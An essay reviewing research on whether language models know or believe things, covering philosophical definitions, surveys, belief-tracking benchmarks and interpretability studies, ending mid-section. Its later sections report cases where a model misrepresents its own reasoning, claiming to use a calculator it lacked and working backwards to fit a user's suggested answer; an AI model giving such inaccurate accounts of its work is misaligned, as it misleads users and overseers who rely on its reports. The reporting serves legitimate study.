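The philosopher Crispin Sartwell defined knowledge as true belief but set a high standard for belief. In Fierro and colleagues' version, a model that knows a statement must also believe everything that follows from it and nothing that conflicts with it. They describe a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". By this definition, the model would not know the capital, although many published studies would credit it with the knowledge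 after the first answer. A tester using this definition would therefore ask about the capital in several ways, and also ask whether Hamburg is the capital.

Taken literally, the definition would leave people with no knowledge either, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. In practice, Fierro and colleagues would test a sample of the consequences. They tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, with the fact that platypuses are mammals. Its output included the claims that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model did not meet the definition.

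That seems harsh, because people say "mammals don't lay eggs" the way they say "birds fly", without meaning there are no exceptions. When the researchers asked the model to explain step by step, it wrote that platypuses lay eggs instead of bearing live young "like most other mammals".

If knowledge is justified true belief, the tester must show that the model has high confidence in the right answer and a justification for it. The justification could be a training document that states that Berlin is the capital, or sound reasoning from established facts. Such documents are easy to find, but the tester would also have to show that the model's answer came from them. Llama-3 met this definition in its answer about platypuses because the steps in its explanation were correct. Counting those steps as a justification is generous, since a model could write a correct explanation that had nothing to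 do with how it reached its answer.

Another definition comes from Williamson's view that knowledge cannot be analysed into belief and other parts. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to say that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank contains everything the model says, then a model that says "Hamburg" knows that Hamburg is the capital. Fierro and colleagues advise against this version. A separate store of known facts would be more interesting, but they knew of no one who had identified one in a language model. Neither version captures Williamson's view, since he holds that nobody can know something false.

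Linda Zagzebski defined knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, partly to exclude the sort of luck that Gettier described. In the version for models, a true belief is knowledge only if a concern for truth alone produced it. It is unclear how to test a model's motives, but researchers can look for signs of guessing. They might remove the words "the capital of" from the question about Germany. If the model still answered "Berlin", it might be naming the German city that people mention most, and its original answer might have been a guess too. Researchers could also check whether the model distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones. A model could pass both tests without caring about truth, because they test reliability.

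Fierro and colleagues draw the remaining definition from Austin. On their reading, knowledge is belief that leads to further correct predictions. The model has to be right about most of the relevant consequences, but not all. Which ones are relevant depends on the task. For someone visiting the German parliament, they include which city to fly to, so a model that said "Berlin" but booked a flight to Bonn would do badly. Llama-3 met this definition for platypuses, because almost no mammals lay eggs. Like the ability account, this definition depends on what the model can do with a fact, but it still makes knowledge a kind of belief.

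A model could therefore know the capital of Germany by one definition and not by another. It would meet the definition based on prediction if it answered correctly however people asked and used the fact well in planning journeys. But if nobody could find a source or an argument behind its answer, it would not have been shown to meet the definition based on justification.

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

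Fierro and colleagues also asked researchers which definitions they accepted. Of the 105 respondents, about half called themselves philosophers and 36 per cent computer scientists. They were volunteers recruited mostly through mailing lists, so they may not be typical of either profession.

The definition based on intellectual virtue was the most popular with philosophers. It had the agreement of 62 per cent of them and 57 per cent of computer scientists. For justified true belief, the figures were 47 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists. The two groups differed more over true belief, with 52 per cent of computer scientists agreeing with that definition and 49 per cent of philosophers disagreeing. However, the survey did not mention the requirement to believe what follows from a belief, so the philosophers may have been rejecting a weaker definition than Sartwell's.

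Sixty per cent of philosophers rejected the definition based on prediction, and computer scientists were divided, with 31 per cent in favour and 36 per cent against. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their question misled some people. The knowledge bank definition drew the most opposition, with 84 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists against it. Given how the researchers adapted that definition, this result is weak evidence of how much support Williamson has.

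The survey also asked whether language models know things now and whether they could in theory. The remaining respondents were undecided or found the question unclear.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

These answers date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Only 22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know things, so most of the philosophers who said that models know nothing must have had a more specific reason. They may have thought that models have no beliefs, or that models' beliefs do not meet the further conditions for knowledge, but the published results do not show which.

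### What the linguistic tests would then measure

If knowledge is belief that meets further conditions, the linguistic tests may reveal those conditions. "How do you know?" would be a question about how someone acquired a belief, and "perfectly well" would describe how good the basis for that belief is.

If knowledge were defined by good reasons, we would expect people to ask "Why do you know?" Zagzebski's definition instead makes knowledge depend on how a belief arose, so "how" is a natural word to use. A researcher asked how a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany could point to the documents it learned from and to evidence that it was not guessing. But the definition does not explain why people cannot use "Why does it know?" to ask for the same evidence.

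If Dutant is right that "know well" refers to degrees of evidence, a model that learned a fact from many independent sources might know it better than one that learned it from a single page. Adverbs such as "dogmatically" should apply to a model if it has beliefs and holds them in a consistent way.

In the embedded-question test, "The model knows what the capital of Germany is" would mean that the model believes the right answer and that its belief meets the further conditions. This matches how researchers work. They can find out what a model believes about the capital just by establishing which city it favours, but they must also know the correct answer to find out whether the model knows what the capital is.

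## The view that models only reproduce the language of knowledge and belief

A chatbot may write "I firmly believe that the verdict was unjust" simply because people have written many sentences like it. On the view that models only reproduce such language, this fully explains the sentence, and we have no reason to think the chatbot believes anything about the verdict. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gave an early argument of this kind, although he has since rejected the blunter readings of it.

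### The model and the system around it

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the "bare-bones" model from the system that developers build on it. The bare-bones model is a network that predicts tokens and cannot hold a conversation by itself. In BOT, Shanahan's example of a simple chatbot, a program gives the network hidden text that introduces a dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable assistant. The program then adds the user's question and lets the network continue the dialogue.

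A bare language model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan thinks that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are likely to come next, given how people write, rather than who walked on the Moon. The same is true if they enter "Twinkle twinkle" and get "little star", or ask where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed and get "the Shire". We take the first answer to be about the real world, the second to be a line from a nursery rhyme and the third to be about a novel, but for the bare model all three are likely continuations.

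Suppose Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he replies, "I think it's Burundi." She doesn't trust him on geography, so she asks BOT and gets the same answer. She might then say that both of them knew. Shanahan doubts that "know" has the same sense in the two cases. Unlike BOT, Bob understands that Alice has asked him something and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he could look at a map, ask someone else or argue the point if she disagreed.

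Shanahan argues that even if the network knows which words tend to follow which, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything a person could know.

The nursery rhyme shows that a network can predict a word without any information about the world, but not that networks always do so. One good way to predict words in sentences about Burundi is to store where Burundi is, much as Othello-GPT seems to have kept track of a board to predict moves. Shanahan considers the possibility that training produces such mechanisms. He accepts that a network can "encode" knowledge as an encyclopaedia does, and perhaps also some everyday knowledge that no encyclopaedia contains. But he denies that the bare model believes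 any of it, because it can't check its words against anything outside itself.

Shanahan's argument therefore depends less on prediction than on checking. He counts something as a belief about the world only if its holder can update beliefs in the light of evidence from the world. But a prisoner in a dark cell still believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, although he has no way to check. Shanahan could answer that the prisoner lacks only the opportunity to check, whereas the bare model lacks the capacity.

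That answer doesn't apply to every system built on a model. Shanahan says it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, though he thinks the answer for BOT is no. In 2022 he was cautious about more elaborate systems too. A model that takes in pictures might write "This is a picture of a dog" because it has detected a kennel. A robot called SayCan used a language model to suggest actions, such as finding a sponge to clear up a spill, and a separate module to judge which actions were possible. Shanahan thought its use of language was too limited for us to speak without reservation about what it knew or believed.

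### A claim about words

Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says he never held this view and regrets sentences that suggested it. His point was about how words are used, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always the right word for what lies behind a model's output, even when it would be right for a person who said the same thing.

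Shanahan arranges systems in a hierarchy and thinks that "belief" needs fewer caveats for systems higher up. The bare model is at the bottom. He finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in it but misleading to speak of its beliefs, because he ties belief to behaviour and the bare model is completely passive. This resembles the view that models know without believing, but it is a weaker claim, since a printed book can encode knowledge without knowing anything.

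A simple chatbot comes closer to having beliefs than a language model alone, because it does something. Shanahan is willing to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", but he regards this as speaking loosely, because a chatbot that handles only text cannot check whether a pot is full of water. He thinks the word "belief" originally applies to situations like this, where people find something out and adjust what they do and say. Systems that take in images, retrieve web pages, run programs or control a robot come closer to those situations.

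Many chatbots can now do several of these things, so by Shanahan's standard there is less need for caveats than in 2022. If a model looks up a timetable, finds that a train is cancelled and books another, it has adjusted its behaviour to what it found. It still does not live among people as Bob does, but Shanahan treats that as a matter of degree.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a stricter position. It argues that because developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have would be about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, a model could not have beliefs about Burundi, no matter what tools it had.

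However, it is doubtful that we can infer what something's beliefs are about from how it was shaped. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring those that helped people leave descendants, yet most of our beliefs are about other things. Similarly, Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from a model's training objective that it only predicts tokens.

### Words that fit people

Neither argument shows that models have no knowledge or beliefs. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that a model's fluent use of "know" and "believe" is poor evidence that it has either. Models learn from text in which people say they firmly believe things and answer "How do you know?" by naming a source. A network that predicts such text well will produce these phrases in the right places, whether or not it has the states that people use them to describe.

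On this view, further training changes which phrases a model produces, but the model still only reproduces language. Shanahan imagines asking a model to complete a sentence about Boris Frump, a politician whom half the public loves and the other half hates. Before further training, the model might produce praise or abuse with equal probability. If developers then reward politically neutral answers, it will call him something like a well-known politician. The model's first answers don't express its opinion of Frump, and the later answer doesn't show that it has become neutral.

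If developers went further and swapped "know" and "believe" throughout the training text, the resulting model would write "How do you believe that?" and "Why do you know that?", and would describe fanatics as knowing things dogmatically. There would be no reason to think its internal states differed in kind from those of an ordinary model.

A child who grew up among people who had swapped the words would talk like this too, and nobody doubts that children have beliefs. But we have other reasons to think that the child has beliefs, and English speakers developed "know" and "believe" to talk about people, so the words fit people for a reason that doesn't extend to models. If the differences between the two verbs reflect something deeper than grammar, it is presumably a difference between human knowledge and human belief. A model learns the pattern from human writing and would use it equally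 well whether or not its own states differed in the same way. Passing the how/why test may therefore be better evidence about the people who wrote a model's training text than about the model itself.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike language, as people see faces in clouds. Descartes believed that the ability to use words aptly in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Until recently no machine came close to having this ability, so nobody had to ask how reliable the sign was. Freire and colleagues conclude that fluent language may not be enough evidence for attributing a mental state to a machine, but they don't conclude that every such attribution is mistaken.

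The same caution applies to what models say about themselves. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) discusses exchanges in which chatbots talk about their supposed consciousness, and suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. It finds little reason to take such claims at face value, but it also describes current models as more than "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that stitch together bits of language without understanding them.

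### When the model has read about the test

Training text contains both ordinary uses of "know" and "believe" and philosophers' discussions of those words. Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, provides the clearest evidence that this matters. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing about it, but asserting it would be absurd. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does.

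Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise the absurdity. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each by adding "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models had to say whether a speaker of each sentence made sense. Overall, they accepted the sentence with "that's okay" most often, Moore's sentence ("I don't believe that") less often, and the plain contradiction least often. People rank the three in the same order.

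Rewording the second half of Moore's sentence generally made the models no more willing to accept it, so they had not just memorised a bad string of words. They also responded to what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher asks her to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and then comment on it. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it, which is sensible in that setting. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, this context raised their acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for the sentence that was sensible without it.

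In two of the four groups of models, more than 89 per cent of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name. The models may have been applying a rule they had read about instead of working out what Robin must believe, even though their answers seem to show that they grasp the link between assertion and belief.

To investigate, Zheng and colleagues gave the models 12 situations that Robin might be in. For each situation, a model rated how likely she was to say various things. For each thing she might say, it separately rated how likely she was to be in each situation. If the model interprets Robin by reasoning about when she would speak, the two sets of ratings should fit together. In the standard formula, where *s* is a situation and *u* is what Robin says,

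L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S(*u* | *s*).

After hearing what Robin said, the listener gives each situation she might be in a probability L, which is proportional to the situation's prior probability P times the probability S that she would say that in it. So if she would never say something in a given situation, hearing her say it should rule that situation out.

The models' ratings were often inconsistent with each other. Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes that it isn't. Many of the models indicated that she would say the walkway was unsafe and would not say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when they were given that sentence and asked to rate the situations she might be in, they treated this situation as a real possibility. Such inconsistencies became more common when the models reasoned in writing.

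Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences". The mismatched ratings support this, but not conclusively, because the researchers collected ratings only from models, and people might be inconsistent too. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

False-belief tests, which check whether someone can follow a story about a character who is mistaken, show another sign of the same problem. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models sometimes write "this is a classic example of a false belief test" while working out an answer.

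The how/why, adverb and embedded-question tests are open to the same contamination. Philosophers have been writing about "How do you know?" since Austin. If a model judges that "She dogmatically knows that the verdict was unjust" sounds wrong, it may be relying on its general exposure to English or on what philosophers have written about that contrast. Testers can write new examples to guard against memorised ones, but a model may still apply a memorised rule to them.

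### Do I believe that?

In November 2025, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues also published a large study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of whether models can keep track of who believes what. As Dolan (2025) describes in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, they began with 1,000 statements on subjects such as history and medicine, half of them true and half altered to be false. From these they built 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, called the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation, or KaBLE, and gave them to 24 models.

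One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time when X was true but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The models often corrected the belief instead of confirming that the user held it.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released before GPT-4o were 38.6 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For GPT-4o and later models the figure was 34.3 per cent, which is only slightly better. The models tested are old by now. GPT-4o, which the researchers counted among the newer ones, came out in May 2024.

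They did much better when the belief was someone else's. When asked what Mary believed, the newer models were only 1.6 per cent less accurate for false beliefs than for true ones. Zou thinks the results suggest that models lack a good mental model of their users. But the way people ordinarily use English may also explain the difference between "I" and "Mary". A person who says "I believe the shop is shut" is usually telling us about the shop, while "Mary believes the shop is shut" more often tells us about Mary. Some of the models may have treated the first kind of sentence as a claim to check, much as three-year-olds may reject "Andreas thinks that Danny is at work" because Danny has gone home.

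Something similar may explain why Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent when the researchers changed the question to "Do I really believe that X?" Dolan mentions that models may rely on superficial patterns. However, people use "really" to suggest that a belief may not be fully sincere, so the word does change the question for them.

The results on factivity are harder to excuse, because a claim to know a falsehood is a mistake about knowledge as well as about the world. The models rarely pointed this out. Even when they answered correctly, they sometimes relied on knowledge implying truth and sometimes dismissed what the characters knew as irrelevant.

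### Eighteen ways to state a belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the "Do I believe that?" task with 18 expressions and ten open-weight models. The results depended heavily on the expression. Accuracy was higher for true claims than for false ones by 28 percentage points with "believe", 50 with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

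That reversal suggests that the models were checking the claim instead of the user's attitude to it. A model that does this will tend to deny that the user believes a falsehood or doubts a truth. When Nguyen and Salim examined samples of the models' written reasoning, they found that 43 per cent mainly checked whether the claim was true. For false claims, those samples led to the right answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others.

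The models might therefore have been able to do the task but answered a different question. To test this, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers when the claim was false.

| Expression | No added instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
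| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

Because the right answer is always yes, a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. To address this problem, Nguyen and Salim ran a further experiment in which they altered the models' internal workings to reduce the attention given to the claim while answering. The accuracy of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on false claims rose from 59 to 71 per cent. When they asked the same model whether the false claims were true, its accuracy fell only from 83 to 80 per cent, so it had not simply become more agreeable. The effect was small, mixed or absent in the other nine models.

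KaBLE's best-known result therefore seems to be more about which question models answer than about whether they can tell belief from truth. Nguyen and Salim did not test the most advanced commercial models.

### Heeding and choosing the words

A model may also show that it distinguishes knowledge from belief by how far it trusts what it reads. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 forms. They counted a model as persuaded if it then accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

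Reports of belief, such as "My professor believes the capital of France is London", and statements containing words like "might" were among the least persuasive forms. The most persuasive forms included commands such as "Don't forget that the capital of France is London", appeals to authority, emotional appeals and formal language.

The result from Du and colleagues fits the difference between "know" and "believe", although they did not compare those two verbs. "Remember" and "forget", like "know", normally presuppose that what follows is true, and "believe" does not. The models gave more weight to a claim when the wording presented it as established. This was a sensible response to the wording but a bad way to learn facts, because it also happened with false claims. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less influenced.

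*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that verbs such as "thinks" made models more likely to treat a character as mistaken, even in stories where the character was right. Hacker observes that we fall back on "he believed" when someone turns out to be wrong, which may explain this effect. If writers often use "thinks" for mistaken characters, a model trained on their text may come to treat the verb as a sign of error. The same verbs also affected one model's answers about a second character, who always knew the truth.

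According to *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), models commonly show some sensitivity to what characters believe, but they do worse than people, and small changes to the stories can make them fail. These findings are one reason for the dispute about what false-belief tests measure in models.

Choosing the right word is a different skill from interpreting one. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, gave eight models short stories and asked them to pick suitable words. In one story, somebody hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out red and green, the toy *must* be in the blue box. If it rules out only red, the toy *may* be in the blue box.

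The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. A much smaller one, Qwen2-7B, was right 51.2 per cent of the time and got both stories right in only 2.4 per cent of pairs. It must usually have chosen the same kind of word for both stories, which guarantees one right answer and one wrong one. All the models did better when the right word was "must" or "have to" than when it was "may" or "might".

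Li and colleagues then tested "know", "believe" and "doubt", and found that models were better at reporting facts than beliefs. These models too are several generations old, and the gap between the large and small ones suggests that current models would do better.

### Why the scores do not settle the question

A future model that made no mistakes on any of these tasks would have complete command of the words, but people can use words correctly for states they have never been in. Someone blind from birth can learn to use "see" well enough to know that one can see a sunset clearly but not loudly, and her correct use of the word doesn't show that she can see.

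A supporter of the ability account could still say that a model which reliably chooses correctly between "know" and "believe" knows some English. Equal command of the words for types of cheese would support that conclusion just as well, because it rests on the model's ability to use words, whatever the words are about.

Failing a linguistic test also does not settle whether a model has knowledge or beliefs, because having a belief does not require the ability to describe beliefs correctly. A dog can know where its bone is without having any words for knowledge, and a small child can believe that Danny is at home while misunderstanding sentences about what Andreas thinks.

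The KaBLE failures may even count slightly in favour of the view that models have beliefs. When a model refuses to confirm that a user believes a falsehood, it often contradicts the falsehood instead. A person who did that would seem to have beliefs about the subject. The model's behaviour isn't evidence that it lacks such beliefs, but it doesn't prove that it has them, because a system that merely stored the facts could produce the same correction.

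### Two ways to debunk a mind

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two general strategies for arguing that models have no mental states. One, which they call the robustness strategy, starts from failures. If a model has some ability, it should succeed at all the tasks for which that ability is enough. When it fails at one of them, we should be less confident that the ability explains its successes on the others. Similarly, if a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's, the tutor might suspect that he has memorised her questions.

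Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a failure can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the ability. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of separate letters, so the mistake may come from the form of the input rather than an inability to count.

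People also make predictable mistakes at things they can generally do. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Earlier and smaller models often made the same mistake. We don't conclude that people cannot tell Moses from Noah, so the mistake alone should not lead us to that conclusion about a model.

Nguyen and Salim's work offers such an alternative explanation for the KaBLE results. If models confirm false beliefs much more often when told not to check the facts, their earlier failures are weak evidence that they cannot distinguish a belief from a truth. The mismatched ratings in the study of Moore's paradox are more troubling, because no such simple instruction has removed them.

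The etiological strategy explains a model's behaviour by its causes, usually its training, in a way that seems to make mental states unnecessary. Shanahan's remarks about likely continuations can look like this kind of argument, although he denies that he meant them as a reason to rule out belief. Grzankowski and colleagues think that neither strategy is decisive and that both tend to assume what they set out to prove. Even if a model answers "Burundi" because of its training, the training may have given it a belief about Burundi, just as Bob's geography lessons may have given him the belief that explains his answer.

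They recommend what they call modest inflationism, the view that our ordinary practice of attributing mental states gives us some reason to attribute them to chatbots, unless we find a reason not to. They apply this to states such as knowledge, belief and desire, which on some accounts require little more than the right pattern of behaviour, and they urge much greater caution about consciousness. They argue that if a lifetime of letters from a pen pal would persuade us that the writer had a mind, we should not change our view merely because the writer turns out to be a machine.

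The pen pal's letters could have been good evidence in more than one way, however, and training on human text weakens some of that evidence more than the rest. If a chatbot finds out that a train is cancelled and rearranges a traveller's day around it, its success is hard to explain without supposing that it had the information and used it. But if the chatbot writes that it firmly believes the verdict was unjust, we can explain the sentence just as well by the many similar sentences people have written as by a firm belief.

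## What a model's answer to "How do you know?" is worth

If someone asks a chatbot how it knows that the Great Fire of London was in 1666, it will probably mention historical records or Samuel Pepys's diary. A model can pick up such answers from human writing, so a plausible answer may not describe how the model learned the date. How much the answer is worth depends on whether the user wants grounds for accepting the date or an account of how the model learned it.

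### Austin's goldfinch

Austin imagined someone who claims that there is a goldfinch in the garden and is asked "How do you know?" The speaker might reply "By its red head" or "From its eating thistles", naming the features she went by. A speaker can also cite her credentials or her source. Hacker divides the question in much the same way, and adds that it need not express doubt. For example, someone who already knows a secret may ask "How do you know?" when another person lets it slip.

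Austin says a reply can be inadequate. If the speaker has only the red head to go on, we can object that plenty of other birds have red heads, and we may add "Then you don't know". But he says the objector must have a definite gap in mind, for instance that woodpeckers have red heads too, and the speaker does not ordinarily have to show that the bird isn't stuffed. Longworth (2017), in *J. L. Austin*, takes this to show that people who claim to know something should be able to say how they know it, but need not be able to prove it to others. In *Enough is Enough* (Longworth, 2016), he argues that someone can answer every reasonable objection and still not know, because there may be a reason for doubt that nobody is aware of.

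Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a bird, and the model says it is a goldfinch, citing the red face and the yellow bar on the wing. She can look for these markings herself, and if they are there, she has a good reason to accept the identification. But the model may have relied on something else, such as the thistle in the background, and listed the markings because bird guides list them. In that case its answer still gives her good evidence that the bird is a goldfinch, but misinforms her about how the model identified it.

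Credentials are easier for a model to state truthfully. It can say that its training text included a lot about birds, but that is equally true when it misidentifies a bird. A good score on a bird identification test would be a better credential, though the model would have to learn its score from whoever ran the test.

### A fact from training

Training on a passage changes a model's weights slightly, but ordinarily leaves no record of which passage taught the model what. If asked how it knows the date of the Great Fire, a model could truthfully answer that the date probably came from many texts and that it cannot say which. If it cites Pepys's diary instead, it is recommending a source, which may be helpful since the diary does describe the fire, but it is not remembering where it learned the date.

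Models can also get sources wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, declined when a user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a little-known researcher, but when asked about the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper he did not write. Researchers at Anthropic traced this kind of difference to a default tendency to decline, which weakens when the model recognises a name. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to weaken that tendency even though the model did not know the answer. When the researchers artificially weakened the tendency for Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, it assigned him a sport seemingly at random.

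People make a similar mistake when a face is so familiar that they are sure they know the name. They also forget their sources. Few people who know the date of the Great Fire could say which teacher or book they learned it from, and someone who says "At school, I suppose" is making an inference. We still say they know the date. So a model's failure to name its source for a well-known fact should be treated as only weak evidence that it doesn't know the fact.

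### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

The same researchers looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total at about 92. Another part found the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised entry for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

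To check that the memorised entry mattered, the researchers found a different text in which the model used that entry to predict the year 1995. When they replaced the entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

Other models add in ways even less like the methods taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by a "Clock" method, which is roughly like moving a clock's hand forward five hours from nine to reach two. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes circular representations of numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. The model also uses these to work out which month comes six months after August.

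Haiku's explanation misdescribes how it added 36 and 59, but it does prove that the total is 95. The researchers had asked "How did you get that?", which is a question about the process. If they had asked "How do you know that it's 95?", the same explanation might have been acceptable, since anyone can follow the steps and see that the total is right.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through weight changes that improved its predictions, so its explanations did not have to match its method.

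### A fact from a search

A model that looks something up can better answer "How do you know?" Suppose a user asks whether the 12.30 to York is running, and the model finds on the railway's website that it isn't. The page is now part of the model's input, so the model can truthfully name it as the source, and the user can open it herself. This is much like Austin's answer "The keeper reported it".

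Even then, the source a model names may not be the one it used. A model asked about the Great Fire might find an encyclopaedia article and cite it, although it would have written "1666" without searching. A researcher could test this by changing the date in the article and seeing whether the answer changed. This test isn't necessary for the train, which was cancelled after the model's training ended. The model must have got that news from the page, unless it guessed.

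### Reasoning in writing

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the written reasoning does not always describe how the model reaches its answer.

The Anthropic researchers compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its written steps matched its internal computation, which found the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it was using a calculator, but it didn't have one and seems to have guessed.

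The remaining example used the same cosine, but the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to finish the problem, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the reasoning led to the new figure instead. Similar hints did not change the final answer in the square-root problem.

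These are three chosen examples from an old model, and the researchers' method can miss parts of a computation. The examples show that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but not how often it does.

### Planting a thought

Perhaps models would do better if asked about what is happening inside them at that moment. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that conversation alone cannot settle this, because genuine introspection looks the same as confabulation, the sincere invention of a plausible account. He therefore planted the states he wanted models to report, by recording the pattern of activity that goes with a concept and adding it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. If the concept is bread, for example, and the model then reports a thought about bread, it cannot have got the idea from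 the conversation.

Lindsey found that models could sometimes notice and name a planted concept, but even Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms. The model detected concepts best when speaking as the assistant it had been trained to be, so they think the ability comes mostly from later training rather than the initial training on text.

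Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it was. They planted 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told each model that a researcher would plant a thought half the time, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

The results depended on which layer of the network received the concept. In the best layer, Qwen reported a thought 53.9 per cent of the time and Llama 31.7 per cent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time in any layer. Neither reported a thought when no layer had received a concept, though there were only 80 such trials.

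Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had some idea of what the thought was, their wrong answers should often have been close, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald think the models got some answers right because adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", whether or not it has any idea what the thought was. When they added the pattern only until the reply began, Qwen named the concept much less often.

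Some of the reports of detection were doubtful too. With a concept planted at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel that it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still believe the models detect something, because Qwen said yes more often to the real question at the same setting.

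### What a model can put into words

Research on Anthropic's own models gives a more favourable picture. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to identify the part of a model's internal activity that it can report. They began by measuring how a small change at one point in the network affects what the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

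J(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*),

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activity in that layer at token *t*, and *h*(final, *t′*) is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. They took the average over a thousand passages, so that it would reflect a general disposition and not the needs of one text. From this they could work out a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary that tends to make the model say that word.

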